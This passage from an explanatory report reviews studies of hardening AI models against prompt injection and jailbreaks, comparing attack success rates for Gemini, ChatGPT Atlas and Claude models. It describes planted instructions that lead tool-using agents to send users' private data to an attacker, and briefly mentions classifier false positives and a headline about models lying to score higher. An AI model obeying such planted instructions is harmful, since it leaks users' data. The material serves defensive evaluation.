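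These gains are small but statistically significant. Better accuracy on ordinary data probably doesn't explain them, because a more strongly hardened reward model also produced a better chatbot despite having a higher loss on unmodified data than the ordinary one. The main weakness is that the judge was a language model, and a chatbot's style might exploit its errors.

### Google's tests of planted instructions

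*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is unusually informative because it compares old attacks with attacks adapted to the hardened model. Its results are self-reported, since the researchers all worked at Google DeepMind. In their tests, an attacker plants an instruction meant to make Gemini send the attacker a user's private information through a tool such as email.

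To harden Gemini 2.5 against planted instructions, its developers first wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools. Automated attackers then produced thousands of planted instructions that worked. The developers trained Gemini on generated responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted instruction. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior without needing an example answer. The training data included attacks that exploited the email tool, but none that exploited the calendar tool.

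Results were encouraging on 1,799 prompts containing attacks that the team had developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools that the training had left out.

The team then used three automated attackers to develop new instructions against Gemini 2.5 itself. Two write ordinary language, and the third searches for strings of tokens, the word fragments a model processes. The table shows the success rate of each attacker's best instruction.

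| Tool and model | Language attacker A | Language attacker B | Token attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, Gemini 2.0 | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Email, Gemini 2.5 | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| Calendar, Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of the three attack methods fell by about 47 percentage points for both tools, which suggests that protection carried over to the calendar tool. But an attacker who chose the best of the three would still have succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive test.

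The same three attackers supplied the training data, so the test provides little evidence about attackers that search in other ways. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardening either, since Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other respects. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably made it easier to attack with ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted instructions better. If so, hardening did more than the table shows. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data would have settled this and helped check their claim that hardening caused no noticeable loss of ability. For that claim, they mainly cite Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard.

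A much simpler defense did better than the hardened model in the hardest case. When the team followed the untrusted text with a warning not to reveal private information, attacker A succeeded with the calendar tool 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. Combining the warning with the hardened model reduced this to 6.2%. The warning has drawbacks, since users sometimes want the model to share private information, and the researchers suspect that it suits their simple test too well. Still, a developer who compared only the hardened and unhardened models would have missed the more effective defense.

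### Browser agents and the newest models

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a browser agent, which clicks and types on a user's behalf, against a simulated attacker that keeps learning. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It can try out an instruction in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before choosing a final version. When it found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the updated agent to all users.

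This is the same approach as adding new attacks to the monthly updates of Android detectors. Access to the agent's reasoning may let OpenAI find weaknesses before outsiders do. But the company published no success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which it learns by competing against other models. The company reports that its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. Those tests therefore no longer show differences between the models, but a new attacker may still find weaknesses, as happened with Gemini 2.5.

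In another of Anthropic's own tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment. Anthropic reports a success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards around the model. For an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%. Most of the protection therefore came from the safeguards rather than the newer model.

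Attack success rates can vary greatly with the number of attempts and the type of task. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 25 attempts would almost always include a success. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, which an average over single attempts does not show.

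Later models did better. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* relays the company's finding that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test designed by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

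These gains may not all come from adversarial training. Successive models differ in size, data and general ability as well as in safety training, and the published comparisons don't separate these causes. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, even if real attackers used the same methods.

Gray Swan also runs a public comparison, which it says it funds independently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that, across 15 indirect injection attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Current models thus vary widely in their vulnerability to planted instructions. The low rate for Gemini 4 can't be compared with the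 94.6% for Gemini 2.5, because that figure came from an attacker that had adapted to one model and one tool.

Developers can also resist more attacks by blocking more requests. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when those two models refuse high-risk requests, after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. Such changes may be sensible, but they don't show that a safeguard recognizes attacks any better.
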